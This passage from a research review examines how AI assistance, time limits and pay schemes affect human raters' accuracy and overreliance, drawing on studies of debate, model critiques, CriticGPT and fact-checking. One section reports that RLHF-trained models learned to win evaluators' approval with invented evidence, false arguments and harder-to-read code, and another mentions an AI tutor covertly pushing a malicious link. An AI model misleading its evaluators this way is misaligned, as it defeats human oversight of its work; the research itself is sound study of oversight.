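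An experiment with a fixed time limit also can't show how much time the model saves. An unassisted rater would presumably need more than five minutes to reach 77%, but that could mean eight minutes or twenty-five. A developer would need to know how long it takes to choose between a five-minute assisted label and a fifteen-minute unassisted one.

Assistance added 18 points on the exam questions, which had no time limit, and 28 on the stories. This difference doesn't show the effect of the time limit, because the two tasks had different participants and were difficult for different reasons. Extra time lets an unassisted reader finish the story, but it does much less for someone who has never studied the subject of an exam question.

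### How much of the gain was deference?

A rater who isn't good at judging the model can still beat both her own unaided score and the model's by answering when she knows the answer and copying the model when she doesn't. In the preprint *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's chat logs and concluded that this strategy may explain some of the gain on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

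Deference could account for the whole gain. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. She scores 57% alone, as Bowman's participants did. If she instead copies the model on the questions she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of them, she scores about 75.5%, almost the same as the 75.4% that the assisted participants scored.

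The match is partly luck. The model may do worse on the questions people find hard, and people don't always know which of their answers are right. The arithmetic shows that the strategy would have been good enough, but not that anyone used it. The message counts are weak evidence too, because people probably send more messages about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong.

This pattern did not appear in the timed stories, where participants sent an average of 4.53 messages when they were right and 4.54 when they were wrong. In the replication, the averages were 4.35 and 4.59, a difference that could easily be chance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, attribute this to the time limit, because participants couldn't read the whole story and a strategy that relied on already knowing the answer would have been useless.

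That explanation is probably too strong. Unassisted raters scored 48.6% in five minutes, which is what they would score if they worked out 31% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had instead copied the model's answers to the rest, they would have scored about 72%, less than five points below the assisted score. An assisted rater who first searched the story herself would have had little time left to use the model, but asking it for an answer takes only seconds. The score on the stories is therefore better evidence of real checking than the exam score, but deference could still explain most of the gain.

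It is also somewhat unclear from the logs how much the time limit shortened the chats. By Recchia and colleagues' figures, participants sent about 4.5 messages per question on the stories and 4.8 on the exam questions. This difference is much smaller than the one between Bowman's 6.3 and 10.9 turns, so the two teams presumably counted differently. There were almost no restarts on the stories, which is a clearer sign that the time limit, or the nature of the task, changed people's behaviour.

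Deferring to a model becomes a better strategy as models improve, and once a model matches the experts, a non-expert can do no better than copy it. In 2022, the model's best score was 27 points below the human figure on QuALITY and 24 points below it on MMLU. Models have improved so much since then that neither test is likely to leave a large enough gap between a leading model and the experts for sandwiching. A shorter time limit wouldn't help, because it would lower only the people's scores. Researchers could still use these tests with an older model or with planted errors.

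Recchia and colleagues needed harder questions for their own two experiments. They used questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, chosen so that the model would be right 75% of the time. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had no strict time limit and spent a median of about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did seem to help on questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

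The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions written by the model. Ten other people who did the research without AI also scored 73%, so seeing the model's answer brought no clear benefit.

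The extra time did not protect participants from GPT-4's mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. In the previous section's model, time spent checking always reduces reliance on wrong suggestions, but this assumes that raters can recognise evidence against a suggestion, and these participants often couldn't. The experiment had no group with less time, but each participant stated their confidence before and after the research, so the rise was measured within the same people.

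### Arguments under a reading limit

A model that may be wrong could be more useful if it argued for both answers and let the rater decide. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on QuALITY, using hired writers in place of the model. The writers read each story and wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, supported by short excerpts from the text.

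The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story and then up to 30 more to choose an answer. They saw only the story in one condition, the story and the excerpts for both answers in another, and the story, excerpts, and arguments in a third.

| | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

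The accuracy figures cover about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer both hurried and unhurried readers had found tempting. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The excerpts improved accuracy by about five points and saved 15 seconds. The arguments took slightly longer to use and brought no further gain.

Parrish and colleagues concluded that too little time to read the arguments was probably not the main reason for the result. In a pilot, they had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds after some workers complained that 60 seconds was too short. The limit made almost no difference to accuracy, and the small gains from extra time were largest for workers who saw only the story.

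The pilot directly tests how the limit affects accuracy, but only over a narrow range. Two minutes is still a small part of the 15 to 30 minutes that the whole story takes. Most workers in the main experiment also finished before their 90 seconds were up, so a longer limit might not have made them work longer.

The workers had a financial reason to hurry. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer. At 72% accuracy, that comes to about 44 cents per question, or 46 cents a minute for a worker who finished in 57 seconds. A worker who used all 90 seconds and was always right would have earned only 37 cents a minute. Quick answers paid better than careful ones as long as more questions were available, and a longer limit does little to relieve time pressure that comes from the pay scheme.

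Parrish and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the arguments didn't help. The writers had worked separately, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's argument. Many workers also distrusted the arguments, since one of each pair supported a wrong answer. Of 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them later.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added the rebuttals missing from the first study and gave people more time. Writers produced a counter-argument to each original argument. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a pilot. They had five minutes for a first judgement and another five for a second after seeing the counter-arguments. The researchers based the limit on how long the slower judges in the pilot had taken, so that people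 would have enough time to read everything even on difficult questions.

The arguments still did not help. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.1% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. They were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4% with arguments, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

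The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges could expect to earn more by declining to answer unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments, so the slight harm from the arguments disappeared. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the results, because the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. They suspect that reading questions may be a poor fit for debate, especially questions about mood or interpretation, where both answers can be partly right.

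Bowman's participants also had five minutes with QuALITY stories, and they gained 28 points from the model. One reason for the difference is that judges in the two-turn study had relevant excerpts for both answers even in the baseline without arguments, while Bowman's participants had to get such passages from the model. Another is that the chat model could suggest an answer, and its answers were better than the participants' own, whereas two opposing arguments don't favour either answer overall.

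Hurried readers may therefore benefit mainly from seeing the right passage and from having a suggestion that is better than their own guess, while explicit argument may add little. The single-turn study supports the claim about passages, because it tested the excerpts separately from the arguments. Comparing that study with Bowman's experiment is less reliable, since the participants, the number of options and the form of help all differed.

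### Outputs trained to win approval

A time limit may also do more harm when a model has learned to produce outputs that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing evaluators' judgements of a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The evaluators had no assistant. On QuALITY, they saw two options with the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. On programming problems, they had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

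The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. The reward for one came from a model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about the same kind of story. The other used a model of general preferences, built from users' votes between chatbots. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate their evaluators, who wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

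| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators approve more of their outputs. In programming, approvals and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading version, evaluators ended up wrong on more than half of the two-option questions, which is worse than random guessing.

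Wen and colleagues also measured how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, which corresponds to the overreliance rate. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the first reading version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the second. In programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

Evaluators' comments help explain why they caught fewer errors in three or ten minutes after the models were trained. The trained reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. These changes make checking slower or less likely to succeed, so a time limit that works for one version of a model may be too short for the next, even if the new version is no better at the task.

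The three-minute and ten-minute limits applied to different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether evaluators would have done better with more time. The training data provide indirect evidence about time limits at an earlier stage. The people whose judgements shaped the reward in the first reading version had no time limit, yet the model trained on that reward misled the three-minute evaluators more than the other reading model did. Removing the limit for the people who provide training labels was therefore not enough to prevent the problem. Part of the cause may be the reward model, which only imitates those people's judgements and can reward arguments they would have rejected.

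## Critiques and explanations when raters set their own pace

When raters set their own pace, whether assistance saves time or raises accuracy seems to depend on the task and the kind of help.

### Finding every flaw in a summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave raters passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, each with a short summary of one aspect of the text. Raters had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. In half the cases they worked alone. In the other half, they also saw eight critiques written by a model, minus any duplicates. They could click on a critique to use it as their own and edit it.

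Raters had no time limit. The researchers told them to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

Some summaries came from a model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Each writer who planted a flaw later checked which raters had found it and judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

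| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The summaries with planted flaws provide the best evidence in the experiment, because nobody knew in advance what flaws the other summaries contained. The 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

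Assisted raters wrote more critiques, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so they found more real flaws but also made more invalid critiques. By these figures, invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Assistance also made raters harsher. On the model's own summaries, raters found something to criticise 54% of the time without assistance and 78% of the time with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, often missing information, but assisted raters also found more major and critical flaws.

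Time per summary hardly changed. Assisted raters took slightly longer, and the difference disappeared once Saunders and colleagues took account of how many critiques they wrote. Each extra critique went with about one more minute of work. An earlier experiment, which varied the number of model critiques, gives the times in full:

| Model critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found |
|---|---|---|
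| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

With eight critiques, raters found 77% more in the same six and a quarter minutes. The half-minute saving with four critiques is about the size of its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

If writing an extra critique takes a minute, raters who saw eight critiques should have needed about 34 seconds more than those who worked alone. They didn't take that much longer, so the model may have saved them half a minute of searching, which they spent on writing. This is a guess, because the difference is small and the one-minute figure is only a correlation, which could arise because a bad summary gives raters more to write about and may also take longer to understand.

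Assisted raters found about 50% more critiques in total than unassisted raters. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and the number they took from it was about as large as the number that unassisted raters found. They must therefore have written only about half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. Presumably, they spent some of their searching time checking the model's suggestions instead.

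### Choosing the better answer

Before settling on this task, Saunders and colleagues tried one in which raters compared answers. In that task, assistance did make raters faster, though the paper doesn't give the size of the effect. Human-written critiques also made comparisons significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. They dropped the task because it needed far more labeling to show any effect.

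The instructions may explain why raters saved time in one task but not the other. A rater comparing two answers can stop as soon as she is sure which is better. Once she confirms in the text a critique's claim that one answer gets the story's main event wrong, smaller flaws are unlikely to change her choice. A rater asked to find every flaw has to write up the one the model points out and then keep looking.

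If this explanation is right, assistance saves time for raters who compare answers and helps raters who look for every flaw find more of them.

This remains a hypothesis, because Saunders and colleagues did not randomly assign the two instructions while keeping everything else equal. The two tasks also differ in how easy it is to measure accuracy. A comparison is either right or wrong, so each one carries little information. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 1,100 comparisons with assistance and as many without to detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. The researchers used the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the right answer. Doing this for 1,100 items would have brought the total to about 7,700 judgements. The small gain from model critiques may therefore have been real but too small to detect.

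Using unassisted raters as the standard also biases the comparison against assisted raters. If a critique reveals a flaw that most people miss, an assisted rater who acts on it disagrees with the majority and is marked wrong.

The kind of help matters as well as the instructions. In another test, Saunders and colleagues added quotations from the text to the model's critiques, with buttons that took raters to the quoted passages. Raters found no more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute. The quotations made the critiques quicker to check but gave raters nothing new to report. Simply highlighting the longest stretches of wording that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

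A developer who collects comparisons to train a chat model might therefore find that critiques mainly make labels cheaper. If the developer asks people to look for errors, critiques may instead produce a longer list at the same cost per item.

### Code review with a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on errors in ChatGPT's code. For many of the tests, contractors inserted subtle bugs into that code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. The contractors also tested each bug on an earlier critic, aiming for bugs it missed at least once in three attempts.

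Other contractors, with a median of five years' self-reported Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per review, roughly eight times as long as the raters in the summary experiment. In the assisted condition, they started from a review containing the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

Model critics caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors working alone. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the human's 63% of the time.

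On naturally occurring bugs, contractors with CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems than contractors without it, but they were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They contributed mainly by removing bad comments. The combined reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, though still more than reviews by unassisted contractors.

Fifty minutes of skilled work therefore reduced the number of false bugs reported, but did not uncover more real ones. Whether the work is worth paying for depends on how much harm a false alarm does. False alarms might matter a great deal to a developer who uses the reviews as training data, because a model penalised for bugs it didn't write could learn to avoid correct code. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the best balance between missed bugs and false ones for this purpose.

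The fifty-minute median combines assisted and unassisted reviews, so it can't show whether the critic saved time. But it makes it unlikely that contractors missed bugs simply because they had to rush. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap between contractors and models mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their limited knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with certain Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Contractors working alone made fewer comments and stopped before finding all the bugs. A longer limit would not help reviewers who already believe they have finished, but a list of possible bugs gives them a reason to look again.

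The researchers found something similar outside code when they ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The critic had also selected the answers that were reviewed with critiques, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure how much the critiques helped reviewers. But selecting which answers people review is useful in itself, especially when most answers are fine.

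### Explanations or evidence

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), assistance helped mostly by saving time. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true or false, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to be as deceptive as possible. Each group saw a different kind of help.

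Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also got ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.53 minutes per claim. Those who instead got a paragraph from ChatGPT with its answer and reasons were about as accurate, at 74%, but took 1.01 minutes per claim, 60% less than with the passages.

The saving isn't surprising, because ten passages came to almost 1,900 words. Reading them all in two and a half minutes would require a speed of about 750 words a minute, roughly three times an ordinary reading speed. Although they had no time limit, workers must have skimmed rather than read everything, probably with the help of the keywords that the interface highlighted.

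The averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and claims it got wrong:

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers who saw a wrong explanation accepted its answer 65% of the time (the overreliance rate). They often did so because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that the wrong ones needed a closer look.

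ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and workers who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had copied every answer. They corrected 35% of its wrong answers but changed 13% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, by the earlier model's formula, checking would have raised accuracy only if ChatGPT had been right less than about 73% of the time. In nearly half of the cases where workers rejected a correct explanation, they relied on personal knowledge or a guess.

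Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is slower but more reliable than reading explanations. Their figures support this for someone who needs to get a particular claim right. The better choice is less clear for a developer with a fixed number of paid hours and a long list of claims. Out of 100 claims, ChatGPT would get about 22 wrong. People reading explanations would catch about 8 of these errors in 101 minutes, and people reading passages would catch about 12 in 253 minutes. That is 4.6 errors caught per hour with explanations and 2.8 with passages. The ratio of false alarms to errors caught is roughly the same for both.

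The passages also did little to help workers recognise ChatGPT's mistakes. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, passage readers were 54% accurate, which is barely better than guessing, and with 16 people per group the difference could easily be due to chance. They weren't misled by the explanation, but they often couldn't work out the right answer. One reason is that the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only about four claims in five.

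Workers shown both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation were not significantly more accurate than those shown the passages alone, and they took slightly longer, at 2.7 minutes. They said they mostly based their judgements on the passages, so the explanation no longer saved time. When ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, between the figures for the passages alone and the explanation alone. Showing arguments for and against the claim reduced overreliance more, but it made workers less accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right, because they no longer had a single answer to follow.

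### Suggestions from a stronger model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested similar help with a much newer model, GPT-5-mini, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Between November 2025 and February 2026, they recruited experienced online fact-checkers to answer questions on science, general facts, long stories and suspicious behaviour by AI assistants. The model outperformed these raters on most of the tests, so the researchers tried assistance only on questions where the model was least confident. Raters saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation.

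Raters' average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions where the model's main answer was wrong, they improved by five points, which could be chance. Raters adopted one of the model's two suggestions on 61% of those questions, and 22% of the adopted answers were right because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. When raters rejected both suggestions, they were right 29% of the time.

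Raters could only partly set their own pace. A red border appeared if they spent more than ten minutes on a question, but they could continue. Each rater had one hour for up to 17 questions. Ten minutes on each would have taken almost three hours, so the one-hour limit must have been the tighter constraint. Participants without suggestions averaged about three minutes per question, which doesn't show whether suggestions would have made them faster. Calling these participants "unassisted" is also imprecise, because the instructions allowed people to use other AI tools for research as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

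When three raters saw the same suggestions, individual scores rose by ten points on average, but the score of their majority vote rose by only about three, as the earlier model would predict. Without suggestions, the majority vote scored 35.2%, almost seven points more than the average individual. With them, it scored 38.5%, practically the same as one rater.

Xu and colleagues explain many of their results by the effort needed to check a suggestion. When a question is about a long story, a suggested answer tells the rater what to look for, so she can confirm it much faster than she could find it herself. When checking is tedious, as with a long logical expression, raters can accept a wrong suggestion instead of working carefully. Raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. These patterns come from reading small numbers of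 questions after the experiment, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

The same team also tried to save effort by having the model divide each question into about nine smaller ones and ask the rater only about those it was unsure of, which averaged fewer than two. This worked well for some questions that required looking up several facts in turn, but it failed on all 17 questions about deceptive AI behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link, but the model divided the task into questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so having the rater resolve the model's doubts could not reveal the problem.

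### The cost of bad critiques

A bad critique wastes a rater's time if she checks and rejects it, and can make her label less accurate if she accepts it. Suppose she needs 30 seconds to check a critique, and a valid critique of a flaw she hasn't already found saves her three minutes of searching. Critiques then save time if more than one in six is both valid and new to her. If she has to run a program for each check and this takes two minutes, more than two in three must be valid and new.

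When valid critiques repeat one another, a rater spends time reading them without finding anything more. In one example that Saunders and colleagues published, a model wrote eight critiques of a summary about a woman's family, and in five of them it objected that the summary left out the children's names. The researchers had removed duplicates, but critiques that made the same point in different words remained.

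Their experiment with different numbers of critiques suggests that reading the extra ones was still worthwhile. With eight critiques instead of four, raters took about 26 seconds longer per summary and found 0.25 more critiques. That is less than two minutes for each additional critique, while unassisted raters needed more than eight minutes per critique, including the time to read the text. The time difference is again close to its standard error, so the exact time per additional critique is uncertain.

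McAleese and colleagues found that a critique making more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They could adjust the critic to write longer or shorter critiques without retraining it. A rater with plenty of time may prefer the longer version because she can check every claim. If she has only two minutes, she may have to either accept claims unchecked or miss good ones at the end of the list. Sorting critiques by the model's estimates of their helpfulness, as Saunders and colleagues did, reduces this problem if those estimates are reasonably accurate.

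Extra time doesn't eliminate bad critiques either. The code reviewers had fifty minutes and could run the program, but their assisted reviews still contained more false alarms than their unassisted ones. Some invented bugs probably sounded plausible enough to keep, and the reviewers may not have tested every comment they were given.

### When raters choose when to stop

Self-paced experiments can sometimes show that assistance raises the accuracy–time curve. The raters who saw eight critiques found more flaws in the same time, about six minutes. The workers who read ChatGPT's explanations matched the passage readers' accuracy in one minute instead of two and a half. The explanations therefore gave higher accuracy at one minute, unless the passage readers would have been more accurate with less time.

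Self-paced data like these don't show what effect more or less time would have had. In the summary experiment, longer working times were associated with more flaws found. Among the fact-checkers who read explanations in Si and colleagues' study, longer times were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54). The slower fact-checkers may have had different claims to check, and they may also have doubted correct explanations and substituted their own guesses. Copying ChatGPT's answers would have given 78% accuracy, so a fast worker who trusted it could easily have been more accurate than a slow one who didn't.

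The log also doesn't show whether a rater stopped after one minute because she had checked the explanation or because it sounded right. A longer limit would change nothing in either case, since she wasn't using all the time available. A shorter limit might make raters who check explanations skip the check, while leaving the work of those who go by how an explanation sounds unchanged. To find out how many raters are of each kind, an experimenter has to vary the time limit instead of recording how long raters choose to take.

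## Experiments that randomise time pressure

Researchers can learn what a shorter time limit would do by assigning limits at random, but not from logs of self-paced work. Random assignment gives the hurried and unhurried groups, on average, equally hard items and equally careful workers.

Most of these experiments come from research on decision-making. The participants are mainly online workers who solve puzzles or make predictions for less than an hour, and nobody trains a model on their answers. But like raters, they see a suggestion that may be wrong and must decide how much of their time to spend checking it.

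### Logic puzzles against the clock

Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and some rules required working out an intermediate symptom first. Two medicines were acceptable. The better one, which addressed more symptoms, scored 1, the other scored 0.5, and any wrong medicine scored 0.

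The assistant recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who always followed its recommendations would score 0.70 on average. It also gave an intermediate symptom as its reason, which people could easily check.

In Experiment 2, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift. Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned them to different kinds of help, with or without timers on the screen. The timers showed the time left in the shift and the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

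| | Score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Overreliance rate, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without a timer, people who saw the suggestion with the puzzle scored 0.11 higher than people without help and were 10 seconds faster. With the timer, they scored 0.23 higher but were only 3 seconds faster. This pattern is expected if assistance raises the accuracy–time curve. The timer pushed both groups to just over 40 seconds, which left little room for a difference in time, so the benefit appeared as higher accuracy.

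Time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 points among unassisted people but by only 3 among AI-before users, presumably because the latter could fall back on the suggestion. The accuracy advantage of AI-before users therefore grew by 12 points, but the size of this growth is uncertain because each unassisted group had only about 20 people. The growth is about 1.7 times its standard error, and both time advantages are smaller than their standard errors.

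The three-second advantage also understates how much time the assistant can save, because it compares people with very different scores. Hurried people with AI-before scored 0.74 in 41 seconds, while unhurried people without help scored 0.66 in 86 seconds, so assistance let people do at least about as well in half the time.

Time pressure greatly changed how people used the suggestions. The overreliance rate for AI-before rose by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Of every 100 suggestions, 40 were wrong or second-best, and people accepted about 24 of these under time pressure instead of 16. Their average score barely changed, partly because a second-best medicine still earned half a point.

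At the average speeds, a hurried person with AI-before gets through about 29 puzzles in a 20-minute shift, accepting about seven bad suggestions and rejecting five. An unhurried person gets through about 16, accepting fewer than three bad suggestions and rejecting just under four. Time pressure therefore raises the number of accepted errors per hour much more than the number of rejected ones. The faster pace may be acceptable to a developer who wants examples of the assistant's mistakes, but the extra accepted errors are a bigger concern for one who will train a model on every label.

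### Advice before or after a first answer

With the timer, showing the AI's suggestion only after people had given their own answer (AI-after) reduced overreliance but took longer. People in this condition spent 14 seconds more per puzzle than people who saw the suggestion from the start, and their overreliance rate was 15 percentage points lower. The difference in scores was too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with no help, AI-after raised the score by 25 points and added 11 seconds.

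Without the timer, the two arrangements hardly differed in score, speed or overreliance. A labeling team that compared them in an unhurried pilot could therefore miss an effect of order that appears once raters have a quota. By the same arithmetic as before, a hurried person rejects about five bad suggestions per shift with either arrangement, but accepts four with AI-after and seven with AI-before.

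One way to make AI-after faster is to skip the second look when the advice matches the person's first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this design in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. If the second look explains the 11 extra seconds in the puzzle experiment, and a third of first answers differed from the suggestion, the extra time would average about four seconds. However, people may need more than 11 extra seconds on the items where they differ, because they have a disagreement to resolve.

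The results for AI-before and AI-after seem to conflict with those of *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023). Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, first answering alone, then seeing the AI's suggestion and giving a final answer. The researchers separately limited the time before the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

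Time pressure increased reliance on the AI in one experiment and reduced it in the other. Anchoring can explain both results if people anchor on the AI's suggestion in AI-before and on their own first answer in AI-after. Cao and colleagues did find that participants generally stuck to their first answers.

Overreliance on AI-after also rose slightly in the puzzle experiment, from 36% to 44%, which anchoring alone doesn't explain. The rise could be chance. If it is real, it is probably because Swaroop's timer hurried both phases, which also made people's first answers worse. Someone with a poor first answer has less reason to defend it, and is more likely to have already picked the same wrong medicine as the assistant.

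A rough calculation suggests that such coincidences could produce almost half of the observed rise without anyone giving the suggestion more weight. Suppose people choose among five medicines, their unassisted scores equal their share of right first answers, and their mistakes are spread evenly. Without a timer, 34% of first answers would be wrong, and about 8.5% would match any particular wrong medicine. With the timer, these figures would be 49% and about 12%, an increase in matches of nearly four percentage points.

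The two experiments also measured different things. Cao and colleagues' main finding is about how often people followed suggestions overall, while Swaroop and colleagues measured how often people followed suggestions that were wrong or second-best. Extra time could make someone follow more advice overall and still reject more of the bad advice. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to vary the time in each phase, show advice in both orders and report people's first answers separately for right and wrong suggestions.

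### Time limits and money in spam detection

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024, revised 2025), Haduong and Smith used a task much closer to labeling and reported results separately for right and wrong advice. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 24 reviews, answering once alone and again after seeing the AI's label. Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

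Every worker went through three payment schemes in random order, with eight reviews in each. In the first, they earned 50 cents for each right answer. The second also took away 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the third, workers saw a timer and earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Separate groups saw the AI's label alone, the label with influential words highlighted, or the label with a short justification written by ChatGPT.

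The time limit had its clearest effect in the ChatGPT group. Under the limit, these workers switched to the AI's answer less often when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and more often when it was wrong and their first answer was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Workers who saw highlighted words showed a similar pattern. Those who saw only the label adopted correct advice about as often with the limit as without it, but gave up more of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong.

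Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed workers relied more on the AI. That fits the workers who saw only the label, but it can't fully explain the results for the other two groups, who also ignored more of the AI's good advice. A better description is that these workers became worse at telling good advice from bad. One possible reason in the ChatGPT group is that workers stopped reading the justifications closely. ChatGPT justified whichever label the researchers gave it, so its confidence didn't indicate whether the label was right. But a careful reader could still have spotted a false label if the argument for it was weak.

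One worker said they "just went with" the AI's decision on timed reviews but looked for typos and missing punctuation on untimed ones. Only two workers described relying on the AI significantly or entirely when timed, so their comments can't explain the average result.

The timers made people work faster than they had to. Workers took about 20 seconds per timed review, although they had 30. People solving alien puzzles finished in 41 to 55 seconds when the timer recommended 60. In both experiments, a timer set close to people's normal pace would probably still have made them faster. A team that wants raters to use a full minute may therefore need a longer limit, or no visible countdown.

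The threat of losing money, by contrast, slowed workers down. They took 40% longer over their first answers and 10% longer over the AI's advice, but were hardly more accurate. The size of the slowdown is unclear because the paper also reports 30 seconds per review for both untimed schemes, which doesn't fit with a 40% increase.

Extra time probably couldn't have helped much. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than chance, and these workers' first answers were no better. Their accuracy is nearly the same whether they answer quickly or slowly. At 55% accuracy, a worker loses an average of 8.5 cents per review under the penalty scheme, so the penalties mostly reflect bad luck.

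The accuracy figures need caution because the paper's table lists identical accuracies for all three groups, although according to the text, ChatGPT's justifications significantly improved accuracy. The figures for switching answers don't depend on that table.

### People who tend to accept suggestions

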